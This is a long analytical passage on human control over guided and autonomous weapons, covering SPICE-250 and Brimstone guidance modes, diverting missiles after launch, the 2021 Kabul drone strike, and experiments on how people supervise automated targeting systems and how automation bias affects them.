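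It is not entirely clear who chooses the individual vehicle. According to Rafael's press release, as carried by Valpolini (2019) in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, the pilot selects the target type in flight and "allocates a target to each weapon". The bombs then navigate to the vicinity, recognise their targets and home in. Donald, in *Spice-250 Gets AI Update*, mentions only that the pilot assigns a type. Even if the pilot picks one particular lorry, a profile of that model of lorry can't distinguish it from another of the same model beside it. Something else, such as the lorry's position or an unbroken sensor track, must link the pilot's choice to the object in the bomb's image several minutes later. Without that link, the weapon selects the target from all the vehicles that fit the profile.

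C4ISRNET asked Weiss whether the bomb would choose a secondary target if it couldn't find the one a person had selected. He answered that this was a matter of "user-defined policies and rules of engagement", and that users also decide how probable a match has to be. The article adds that Rafael might build in automatic selection of a secondary target later if customers showed enough interest, so in 2019 the function was a possible upgrade. Sari considers a more capable weapon that searches for several kinds of target, ranks what it finds and distributes its attacks. He offers this as a configuration for legal analysis, not as a description of the bomb that Rafael announced.

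What to do when nothing matches is a more pressing question for a glide bomb than for a drone that can keep circling, because the bomb has no engine and will come down within minutes. As with the Harpy NG, someone has to decide beforehand whether it should attack something else or ditch in an empty area.

Weiss said the recognition mode was ready for delivery. The following year, FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* described the SPICE-250 as not yet operational, but quoted his claim that it could "make out a target with no human involvement". Rafael describes the SPICE family as proven in combat, but that record began with older models and doesn't show whether the SPICE-250 can recognize moving vehicles by type.

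### What the crew can do after release

| Weapon and mode | What settles the individual object | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, laser | The person aiming the laser | Move the laser spot |
| Brimstone, laser and radar | The person aiming the laser, with the radar helping to track | Move the laser spot |
| Brimstone, radar only | The missile, within the preset area | Nothing |
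| SPICE-250, operator taking part | The operator, helped by the recognition software | Abort or retarget by data link |
| SPICE-250, autonomous homing | The bomb, within the assigned type and target | The same, if someone is watching and the link works |

With laser guidance, somebody has to keep looking at the target and is therefore in a position to notice a mistake. The crew can steer the missile away by moving the laser spot. Switching the laser off is less certain to help in the combined mode, because a missile that already has the vehicle on radar may still be able to steer toward it.

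In Brimstone's radar-only mode, the crew fails three of the four tests for an override. They receive no picture from the missile, they have only seconds to act, and they have no link to it. In 2006 Mulholland listed a data link as a future improvement. The crew's authority and readiness therefore hardly matter, and they may already be flying away, which the missile was designed to let them do.

SPICE-250 has a two-way data link and can send video, which gives a standby operator something to look at. Weiss claimed that a crew can abort or retarget the bomb until a few seconds before it hits. Like similar claims for the Harop and Fire Shadow, this comes from the maker, and no public test supports it. Distance is less of a problem than it was for the Harop's ground station. By the same horizon formula, a jet at 10,000 metres has a direct line to the ground more than 400 kilometres away, although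 hills, jamming or a hard turn could still break the link.

The first limit may be the operator's attention. An aircraft carries the bombs four to a rack, and Rafael promotes them for high-volume attacks. If four bombs reach their targets within ten seconds, one person has two and a half seconds for each picture, and Weiss's "few seconds" before impact must fit within that time. C4ISRNET also reports that the weapon may transmit a burst of still images instead of live video. Stills would be good enough to check the damage afterwards, but they make it harder to notice somebody walking into the frame.

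### Whether choosing the mode is enough

There is a good case for placing the human decision at the point when people choose the mode and its limits, because they can then consult maps, intelligence and legal advice before they are under time pressure. Those limits restrict the weapon even if a tired supervisor fails to intervene, since a Brimstone that has passed its stop-search distance accepts no further target. The RAF's record in Libya suggests that crews did choose between modes. They used the laser for months against scattered vehicles near civilians and kept the automatic mode for a mass of armour in the desert.

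The ICRC comes close to this position on legal grounds. According to the Lieber Institute post, the ICRC argues in its recent paper on autonomous weapons that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful. They can't do so after activating a weapon that selects its own targets, so they must be satisfied at activation that every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, will be lawful. The ICRC wants strict limits on target types, area and duration because nobody could honestly give that assurance without them. This standard is far more demanding than requiring a human to choose the mode. A crew might meet it for a stretch of empty desert but would find it very hard to meet for a main road.

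Sari objects that at activation there is nothing yet to judge. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van. He also cites the 1977 treaty on the conduct of hostilities, whose drafters gave those who launch an attack separate duties from those who plan it, because earlier observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed.

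How much may have changed depends on the age of the information when the weapon arrives:

*age at impact = time from the last look to release + time of flight*

The original Brimstone had a range of 12 kilometres and a top speed of Mach 1.8, or roughly 600 metres per second, so a shot at full range takes at least 20 seconds. For SPICE-250, assume a glide of 100 kilometres at 200 metres per second, which takes 500 seconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h could then have travelled this far since anybody last looked:

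| Attack | Age at impact | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, crew watching until release | 20 seconds | 280 m |
| Brimstone, report ten minutes old | 10 minutes 20 seconds | 8.6 km |
| SPICE-250, crew watching until release | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 6.9 km |
| SPICE-250, report ten minutes old | 18 minutes 20 seconds | 15 km |

In the first case the argument for control at release is convincing. Twenty seconds is short, and a crew that has just watched an empty plain can be fairly sure that no bus will cross it. But Brimstone's indirect mode exists for targets that the crew can't see, and Think Defence notes that sources outside the aircraft can supply the target area. In that case most of the delay comes before release, and improving the missile can't shorten it. The flights are also getting longer. Hughes, in *UK MoD awards MBDA contract for Brimstone 3B advanced software upgrade*,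 reports more than 20 per cent more range and 30 per cent more battery life.

For SPICE-250, the eight minutes between release and impact are too long for a decision at release to count as full control over a road or a town. Someone could look again through the data link before impact, which would be more useful than any refinement of the target type. Choosing autonomous homing therefore partly determines whether anybody will look again. Sari observes that the operator can move the boundary between operator and machine in this weapon, so two air forces could own identical bombs and exercise very different control over them.

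The argument also assumes that a person does the choosing. On an extended-range version of the SPICE-250 with a small jet engine, either the pilot or automated mission planning defines the target type, the location and the characteristics of the strike, according to Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine*. If software fills in the limits and the pilot accepts them on the way to the release point, the decision that was supposed to provide all the human control becomes an approval, open to the automation bias that Sharkey warns about.

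## Missiles steered away after launch, and the Kabul strike of 2021

People have the best chance of stopping a strike after launch when the missile is laser-guided, because the person aiming the laser is already watching the target and steering the missile. Armed forces have steered such missiles into open ground when civilians appeared after launch. An American drone crew used the same kind of weapon in Kabul on 29 August 2021 and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because everyone involved in the strike believed the area was clear.

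### Moving the laser spot

A laser designator emits coded pulses, and the missile homes in on reflections that carry the same code. The U.S. Air Force's *Handheld laser marker project team targets improvements* describes a portable marker that guides a Hellfire this way. If the operator swings the laser from a car to an empty field, the missile turns towards the field.

From a drone 5 kilometres away, the operator can shift the spot 40 metres to one side with a turn of less than half a degree. The missile needs about 2 seconds to divert that far, according to the formula given earlier. The spot must also stay within the seeker's field of view, which covers less ground as the missile approaches, so a late jump to a distant point could leave the missile with nothing to follow.

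Soldiers call this manoeuvre "shift cold". According to the legal website Just Security, the person doing it may be a pilot, a drone's sensor operator or a soldier on the ground, because the laser doesn't have to be on the aircraft that fired the missile. Bombs that steer to stored coordinates usually can't be diverted, because the crew sets the point of impact before release.

With a camera-guided weapon such as SPICE-250, the operator marks a new point in the picture from the camera in the weapon's nose, and the weapon homes in on that instead. As with the Harop, this depends on a radio link to the weapon, and the view narrows during the approach. A laser-guided missile needs no such link, and the operator's camera stays on the aircraft, where it can keep the whole street in view. If the aircraft is a drone, its crew still needs a radio link to it.

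Just Security puts flight times at under 30 seconds to over a minute. It points out that a longer flight gives civilians more time to wander in but also gives the crew more time to react. Suppose a crew needs 8 seconds to notice somebody, decide and divert the missile. Whether the missile flies for 20 seconds or 60, only people who arrive in the last 8 seconds are too late for the crew to divert it. A longer flight therefore adds little danger if the crew notices everyone who arrives, but a good deal if it misses some of them.

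The crew also needs somewhere to send the missile. A Hellfire often carries a warhead of less than 20 pounds. A 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb is less agile and has to land much farther from the people it is meant to spare. Planners can pick an empty spot in advance, but Just Security notes that in fast-moving operations they often lack the time or the knowledge of the area, and that the problem is worse in towns. If no spot has been picked, the crew must judge while the missile is in flight who might be at the new point of impact, how much the target matters, and whether they have the authority to give it up.

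The American manual on close air support calls diversion after launch "a procedure of last resort" and warns staff not to present it to decision-makers as a way of reducing civilian harm. Just Security attributes this caution to the short time available and the unpredictable results. The warning is also sensible because a commander who counts on being able to divert the missile may approve a shot that he would otherwise have refused.

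### Diversions that armies have made public

The most detailed public example is an Israeli army video from the 2014 war in Gaza. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact After They See Civilians Entering* (2014) describes soldiers tracking a man, whom they had identified as a terrorist, as he left a building. They launched the weapon with 30 seconds to impact. With 20 seconds left, one soldier warned that the man might have gone back inside and that they might have to abort. Another could no longer see him. They decided to wait until the last second and then set the weapon off in an open area, but a third soldier shouted that there were people there too. Seconds later the weapon exploded on open ground.

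Several people were able to talk the problem through in twenty seconds, and they were already looking for reasons to stop. Even so, the place where they meant to divert the weapon turned out not to be empty. TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, doesn't report whether anyone there was hurt, and it calls the weapon both a missile and a bomb.

Ynet's *IDF releases footage* describes a second case in less detail. The Israeli army said that during a strike in Gaza, its forces spotted civilians gathered near a Hamas member and steered the munition away because it could not be cancelled after launch. Just Security argues that steering a weapon towards a place with fewer civilians continues the original attack and isn't a new attack on those civilians, since the law would otherwise forbid the choice that harms the fewest people.

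Other Israeli videos are easy to mistake for footage of weapons being diverted in flight. The Algemeiner's *IDF Releases Video Showing Pilot Aborting Air Strike After Spotting Children* (2021) covers footage of pilots calling off a strike, apparently before they had released anything. In another video, reported by All Israel News, someone announces one minute to the strike, then a second voice calls out that a child is outside and orders a halt. It is unclear whether a weapon was already in the air. Holding fire is far easier than diverting a weapon after release, which requires finding an empty place for it to land.

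The army chose which of its recordings to publish. TheBlaze connected the 2014 footage to a threatened United Nations investigation, which Israel was preparing to answer with evidence of its care for civilians. The videos are good evidence that crews can divert a weapon in flight, but they don't establish how often crews do so. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how often civilians came into view after launch and how often the crew noticed them. An army has little reason to publish recordings in which civilians appeared and nobody spoke up before the missile hit.

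The American record consists of general descriptions. Just Security reports that the United States and its partners used the tactic in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that the detailed rules for it are typically classified. It also quotes a 2016 addition to the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, which mentions aircrews who diverted a munition when they unexpectedly became concerned about civilians. Neither source gives the date or location of a specific diversion, or how many seconds were left.

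### Eight hours on a car, two minutes on a courtyard

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport during the evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that his forces then received more than 60 reports of imminent threats within 36 hours (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to Islamic State Khorasan (ISIS-K) when a white Corolla pulled up.

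The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A strike cell in Qatar, the team that directed the drones, followed him for eight hours. According to Janes, the commander of ground forces at the airport, General Chris Donahue, approved the launch.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings on one page, and he gave reporters further details. After lawsuits by *The New York Times*, Central Command released about 25 minutes of drone footage (Gulf Today, *Pentagon releases first video of botched Kabul airstrike*, 2022) and then 66 redacted pages of its own investigation (JURIST, *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone*,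 2023).

The following timeline combines McKenzie's account with Said's statements, as given in KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. The entry on the CIA's warning comes from *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, and the last entry comes from the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

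| Moment | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard | U.S. Central Command |
| About 2 minutes before launch | Evidence of a child is on the video | Said, in KTVZ |
| 9 seconds before launch | Four adults and two children are visible | Said, in Just Security |
| Just after launch | The CIA warns of civilians, possibly including children in the car | Three unnamed sources, in Lillis and colleagues |
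| 4:53 pm | The missile hits the car | U.S. Central Command |
| 20 to 25 minutes after impact | Two witnesses learn of possible civilian casualties | Central Command's investigation, in Washington Examiner |

The reported times don't match exactly. McKenzie gave times only to the minute, so the car may have stood in the courtyard for between one and three minutes before impact. ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* reports that drone operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, while a child was parking the car and others were in and around it. The warning is the least certain entry. The CIA declined to comment on it, and The Jerusalem Post's *CIA warned US military of children's presence as drone strike hit Kabul* reports that its exact timing is unclear.

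McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but at the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are fair, because the cell had studied the car for eight hours but the courtyard, where the people in and around it died, for only a few minutes. CIVIC (2021), the Center for Civilians in Conflict, lists Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and a two-year-old called Hayat among the dead. McKenzie explained that the cell fired at that moment because the car was stationary, which was meant to reduce the risk to civilians. That precaution would have made sense on an empty road, but in a family's courtyard it meant firing just as the children came out to the car.

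### What the crew could see and do

The children were in the footage, but the cell reported only two adult men, one inside the car and one beside it. According to U.S. Central Command, analysts who reviewed the footage later found a few partly hidden forms moving briefly in the compound. News reports differ on whether Said found that evidence of a child was visible to the cell at the time. KTVZ reported him as saying it was not, while Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* describes it as visible to them. His comment that one had to be "no kidding looking for it", quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), explains the difference, because the evidence was on the screen but nobody recognised it.

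Just Security calls Said's judgement remarkably generous and asks why, after two decades of strikes that killed children, the cell had nobody trained to look for them. The inspector general's defence is that his team had weeks to study what the crew saw once, in real time. That is a good reason not to blame an individual for missing a blurred shape, but it doesn't answer the question about staffing. If children are hard to spot on such video, there is a stronger case for giving someone the sole task of looking for them.

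Lack of time was not the main obstacle. McKenzie's timeline doesn't include the moment of launch, but if the missile flew for 20 seconds and the crew had to move the laser at least 3 seconds before impact, they would have had 137 seconds to act after the first sign of a child. For the first 120 seconds, they only needed to hold fire. Nine seconds before launch, they would still have had 26 seconds to act. The Israeli soldiers in 2014 began to have doubts with 20 seconds left and diverted their missile.

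On the same assumptions, fewer than 17 seconds remained for the CIA's warning to reach the person holding the laser, for that person to believe it, and for the crew to choose another point of impact. Just Security notes that the CIA's analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell. Lillis and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether the military had told the analysts it was about to fire. The laser could still redirect the missile, but communication between the people who had apparently noticed the children and the people who could spare them was too slow.

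Commanders in the field had the authority to order such a strike without asking their superiors, so they could presumably have called it off as well. It is more doubtful that they were ready to do so. They believed that the car was a bomb about three kilometres from a crowded airport, so aborting the strike could have seemed likely to cause more deaths than it prevented. They would also have needed a safe place on a residential street to divert the missile. In his account of the precautions, McKenzie described how the crew had set the warhead to explode inside the car, but he mentioned no alternative point of impact.

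### When the crew believes the attack is right

An operator diverts a missile only after concluding that something is wrong. In Kabul, the cell had grown more convinced all day that the car was a threat. It thought a laptop bag matched intelligence about the airport bombing, and it mistook water containers for explosives. In its summary, the Department of Defense blamed the strike on "execution errors", confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes), and communication breakdowns.

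Even a crew without that bias could have gone wrong if it began with the wrong estimate. The rule for updating a belief is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose a blurred shape is five times as likely to appear on the screen when there are children in the courtyard as when there are none. A crew that first puts the chance of children at 1 per cent starts with odds of 1 to 99. The shape raises these to 5 to 99, or about 5 per cent, and the crew may reasonably dismiss it. A crew that starts at 50 per cent, which seems more realistic for a family home in the late afternoon, ends at 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how two careful crews could see the same shape and reach opposite decisions.

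An override adds little to an approval when both depend on the same information. Suppose the approval and the override each miss one mistaken attack in ten. If the two checks are independent, one mistaken attack in a hundred gets through. If both depend on the same misreading of the same video, the figure stays close to one in ten. In Kabul the crew had both safeguards, but neither helped, because the same people who might have diverted the missile had just decided to fire it.

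The belief persisted after the explosion. Observers took a large fireball as proof that the car had held explosives, but the most likely cause was a propane tank behind it. Days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the strike "righteous". Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, describes a similar case from May 2017, in which the military justified a strike by the American-led coalition against Islamic State by the speed of a vehicle. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly identified the dead as children. In both cases, people recognised what the video showed once they reviewed it with a different question in mind.

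A person on standby beside a weapon in automatic mode would usually be worse placed to catch a mistake than the Kabul crew. The machine has already classified the object as a target, and the supervisor has seconds to reject that classification, often with a poorer picture than the crew had. The supervisor's one advantage is having less invested in the decision, having played no part in it. The CIA's analysts were in a similar position and, if the unnamed sources are right, did notice the civilians. But a supervisor who sees only the machine's symbol for a hostile vehicle cannot check it against another view of the scene and will tend to repeat the machine's mistake.

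A machine could in principle provide the second view. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a targeted building after launch and asks whether a weapon should then abort by itself. Preventing the harm seems just to her. A laser seeker couldn't detect the child, because it detects only the reflected laser spot, so software would have to search the drone's video. The software would be unaffected by the crew's conviction about the car, but it might have as much trouble as the crew detecting a half-hidden child. Its warning would also achieve little if the crew could dismiss it as easily as the shapes on the screen, which they either dismissed or never noticed.

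Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how crews check for civilians before they fire. The most useful way to apply these would be to add a separate observer who sees the same video, has no part in choosing the target, and can speak directly to whoever controls the laser. That observer would have to start work before launch, when raising a doubt would only delay the strike. The observer would sometimes also stop a strike on a real bomber, and commanders who had lost 13 people three days earlier might not have accepted that risk.

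## Experiments on people supervising missiles and other automated systems

A single case like Kabul shows that an override can fail, but not how often it does. Experimenters can give many people the same decision, introduce errors on purpose and time the responses. In the most relevant experiments, people supervised simulated cruise missiles, search munitions and drones, or identified targets with advice from a computer. None of them had to stop a homing missile seconds before impact, so the results only partly apply to that situation.

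### Redirecting missiles in flight

Crews could not redirect earlier Tomahawk cruise missiles after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can receive new GPS coordinates in flight, so somebody has to watch the missiles and redirect them when the situation changes. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulation of this job with 42 Navy participants.

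Each participant had two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat window and a table of the missiles that could still be retargeted. When a missile needed a new target, the participant chose one according to preset rules of engagement and orders from superiors. Participants also received questions by chat, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters used the speed of the answers to measure workload and their correctness to measure situation awareness, or how well the participant knew what was going on.

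Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance. A later analysis of the tests suggested that performance drops markedly once a person is busy about 70 per cent of the time. It compared this with the work of air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The effect on situation awareness is less certain. Cummings reported no significant difference between workload levels and suspected that the chat questions were a poor measure, but the later analysis found a significant decline with 16 missiles.

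The 70 per cent threshold refers to a simple ratio:

*share of time busy = number of interventions × seconds per intervention ÷ seconds available*

If each intervention takes 8 seconds, a supervisor who makes about five a minute is busy about 70 per cent of the time. The 18 seconds left in each minute don't prevent delays, because problems arise at uneven intervals. If two missiles need attention at the same moment, the second has to wait 8 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a cruise missile hours from its target, but too long for a homing missile in its final approach.

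The experiment also produced an unplanned result. Many of the Navy personnel taking part answered their chat messages before dealing with urgent retargeting, although the experimenters had told them repeatedly that chat was the least important task. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the notice of a retargeting problem. Chattiness had a correlation of −0.29 with overall performance, so it accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between scores. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory.

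The Tomahawk task was easier than a standby override in one important respect, because participants moved missiles between known targets and didn't have to recognise from a picture that a missile was heading for the wrong thing. We therefore can't infer from the figure of sixteen how many homing weapons one person could supervise, and experiments with drones suggest that no general number exists. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently, but the task was to monitor the aircraft's condition. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* also had to analyse sensor data and decide where to send each drone. They managed fairly well with three drones and found it harder with more than six. A maker's claim that one person can supervise a dozen weapons means little without a description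 of what that person has to check.

### Approval against veto

Automation researchers call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval, veto and manual control in a simulation where one operator used several remotely operated vehicles to find targets. Approval had clear advantages over both alternatives.

In another simulation, by contrast, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time, and performance was best on several measures when the operator had a veto. In a similar test, however, operators with a veto showed evidence of automation bias.

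These findings needn't conflict, because the better arrangement depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the person gets round to checking, and what the experimenters count as success. Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are mistakes. The operator manages to check a share *k* of them in time, catches 90 per cent of the mistakes among those, and never rejects a correct target. Then:

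*mistaken attacks under approval = 10 × k × 0.1*

*mistaken attacks under veto = 10 × (1 − 0.9k)*

| Share checked in time | Arrangement | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Approval | 72 | 0.8 |
| 80% | Veto | 90 | 2.8 |
| 20% | Approval | 18 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Veto | 90 | 8.2 |

In the upper half of the table, the veto leads to more targets destroyed and approval to fewer mistakes, so an experimenter's preference would depend on which of the two is scored. When time is so short that the operator can check only one target in five, the veto stops hardly any mistakes. Approval still prevents nearly all of them, but it also prevents most of the correct attacks, so a commander under missile attack will not want it.

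The table assumes that the operator checks a target before approving it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons warning that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement. An operator like that lets every mistake through under either arrangement.

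### Accepting and rejecting the machine's answer

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Researchers also study the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested errors of commission on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether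 they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

The cadets were compared with 702 university-educated young people from an earlier experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias in that experiment followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

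In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and trust in AI. They estimated that the wrong advice misled the cadets in 8.3 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent.

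The experiment can't establish that military training caused the gap between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets had volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the civilians could hardly tell the aircraft apart and had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task is probably not the whole explanation.

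Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with advice, and the count for the cadets covers 516. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Wrong advice may also have overturned right answers more often than 8.3 per cent of the time, because some cadets who received wrong advice had already made the same mistake.

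The description of the adviser had a clearer effect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the effect of the testing description as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which is fair if the description is accurate. An army tells its operators that a weapon has passed its trials before issuing it, so they will usually be in the more trusting condition, even when the weapon meets something the trials didn't cover.

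Soldiers don't always favour a machine's advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers built a replica of an AI system that helps to select military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In an account for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) that appears to describe the same research, the experimenters write that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from the machine. More detailed information removed the difference. They found no automation bias, but they warn against relying on a single study.

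This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel will approve whatever a computer proposes. It is less reassuring about a standby override, because the participants were deciding whether to approve a strike. A distrustful soldier's hesitation prevents an attack that needs approval, but not one that goes ahead unless someone stops it. The result also does not show that the participants were better at telling good targets from bad ones. Distrust of a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian.

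Time pressure may make a wrong answer from a machine more damaging. The evidence comes from medicine, where *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects judgements in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but participants moved further towards the AI's answer and their performance fell more when that answer was wrong. Researchers often measure this movement as the weight of advice:

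*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

If a doctor first estimates 20 per cent, the AI suggests 60 and the doctor settles on 40, the doctor has given the AI's suggestion a weight of 0.5. A weapon's supervisor can't choose a value in between, because the attack either continues or stops. But a supervisor who gives the machine's classification more weight when hurried will need stronger evidence to overrule it and will have less time to find that evidence.

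### Attention on a long watch

When a supervisor with a veto fails to stop a mistaken attack, the error is closer to one of omission than one of commission. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after a recommendation had prompted them. Outside the laboratory, a supervisor often has no such prompt. If a seeker matches a tractor to its stored profile of a tank, it raises no alarm, and the display looks the same as it would for a real tank.

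Cummings points out that situation awareness can decline under a light workload, because people become bored and complacent, as well as under a heavy one. Supervisors also have to concentrate on tasks while watching for alerts, and the two interfere with each other. Concentrating makes a person less sensitive to outside events, while watching for alerts requires a readiness to be distracted. Each switch between them takes time and reduces accuracy. In her example from 1987, air traffic control called a Northwest Airlines crew with a new clearance while they were going through a checklist before taxiing. They never finished the checklist and took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and 154 people died.

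Delays in noticing that a machine needs attention can reduce the number of machines one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added several kinds of waiting time to a model that predicts how many drones an operator can control. The predicted number fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because of waits caused by lost situation awareness. Under a veto arrangement, where the drones need the operator least, such waits still cut the number by 36 per cent, which would, for example, reduce ten drones to about six.

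Giving supervisors other work keeps them awake but distracts them, as the chat window did. Leaving them with nothing to do makes boredom more likely. Short shifts and planted test targets might help, provided the crew can always tell a test from a real attack.

Laboratory sessions probably make supervisors look more alert than they would be on duty. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets knew that another aircraft was about to appear. An operator on standby may wait for hours without knowing whether anything will happen. But the cadets did not fear for their lives, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had reason to fear incoming missiles. Fear may sharpen attention, but it also makes shooting look like the safer choice.

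### How many seconds a person needs

Many of the times in these experiments are limits that the experimenters set. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no drone training watched 40-second videos of drone flights. When a critical situation arose, a sound signalled that they should take over. The video ran for ten more seconds and stopped, and they then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. They had at most 17 seconds in total, and the picture was still for the last seven, whereas a real weapon keeps flying while its supervisor decides.

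*Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) reports measurements from a task closer to homing weapons. Twelve civilian and military staff at an American air force base managed 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions based on LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the Pentagon developed but never fielded. They compared what they saw with photographs of possible targets on a poster, selected targets with a mouse and assigned weapons to them. They did this by hand in half the trials, and in the other half software coordinated the attack so that all the weapons would strike together.

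The experimenters measured the time from the selection of the first target to the moment the participant authorised or cancelled the attack. The averages, evidently in seconds, were:

| Munitions | With software: total | With software: per munition | By hand: total | By hand: per munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 5.6 | 39 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 36 | 4.5 | 61 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 70 | 4.4 | 105 | 6.6 |

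The figures per munition are simple averages, so they don't show pauses or work that covered several weapons at once. They also leave out the time a participant took to notice the first target, but assigning a weapon with a mouse takes longer than pressing an abort button, which partly offsets this omission.

Carretta and colleagues found that participants attacked nearly all the targets even with 16 munitions, and that there were only two false alarms in the whole experiment. This is encouraging, but there were too few mistakes to measure how well people catch them. After authorisation, the weapons took between one and two and a half minutes on average to complete the attack, which would have been a good opportunity to test an abort, but the experiment didn't include one.

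Averages are also a poor basis for a safety margin, because if a designer allows only the average time, about half the operators will be too late. When participants handled four munitions by hand, the mean time was 39 seconds and the standard deviation was nearly 16, so a participant one standard deviation slower than average would have needed about 55 seconds.

Together, these experiments support a rough allowance of 5 to 10 seconds for one trained and alert person to notice an error, decide and send an abort. This assumes a single weapon, a clear picture and permission to act without asking anybody. The range is an estimate from related tasks, because nobody in these experiments performed the whole sequence, and its lower end is optimistic. A supervisor has to judge whether the object on the screen is a lawful target, which takes much longer than pressing a button in response to an expected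 signal. With several weapons, an ambiguous picture or a distracted operator, 20 seconds to a minute or more is a safer assumption.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a minimum of five seconds for lethal decisions about people and platforms such as vehicles. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, some of which must react within milliseconds. Five seconds is at the bottom of the range above, so the minimum would exclude the most obviously hopeless overrides without ensuring that the others work. Its effect would also depend heavily on whether the five seconds began when the machine proposed the attack or when the operator first had a picture good enough to judge.

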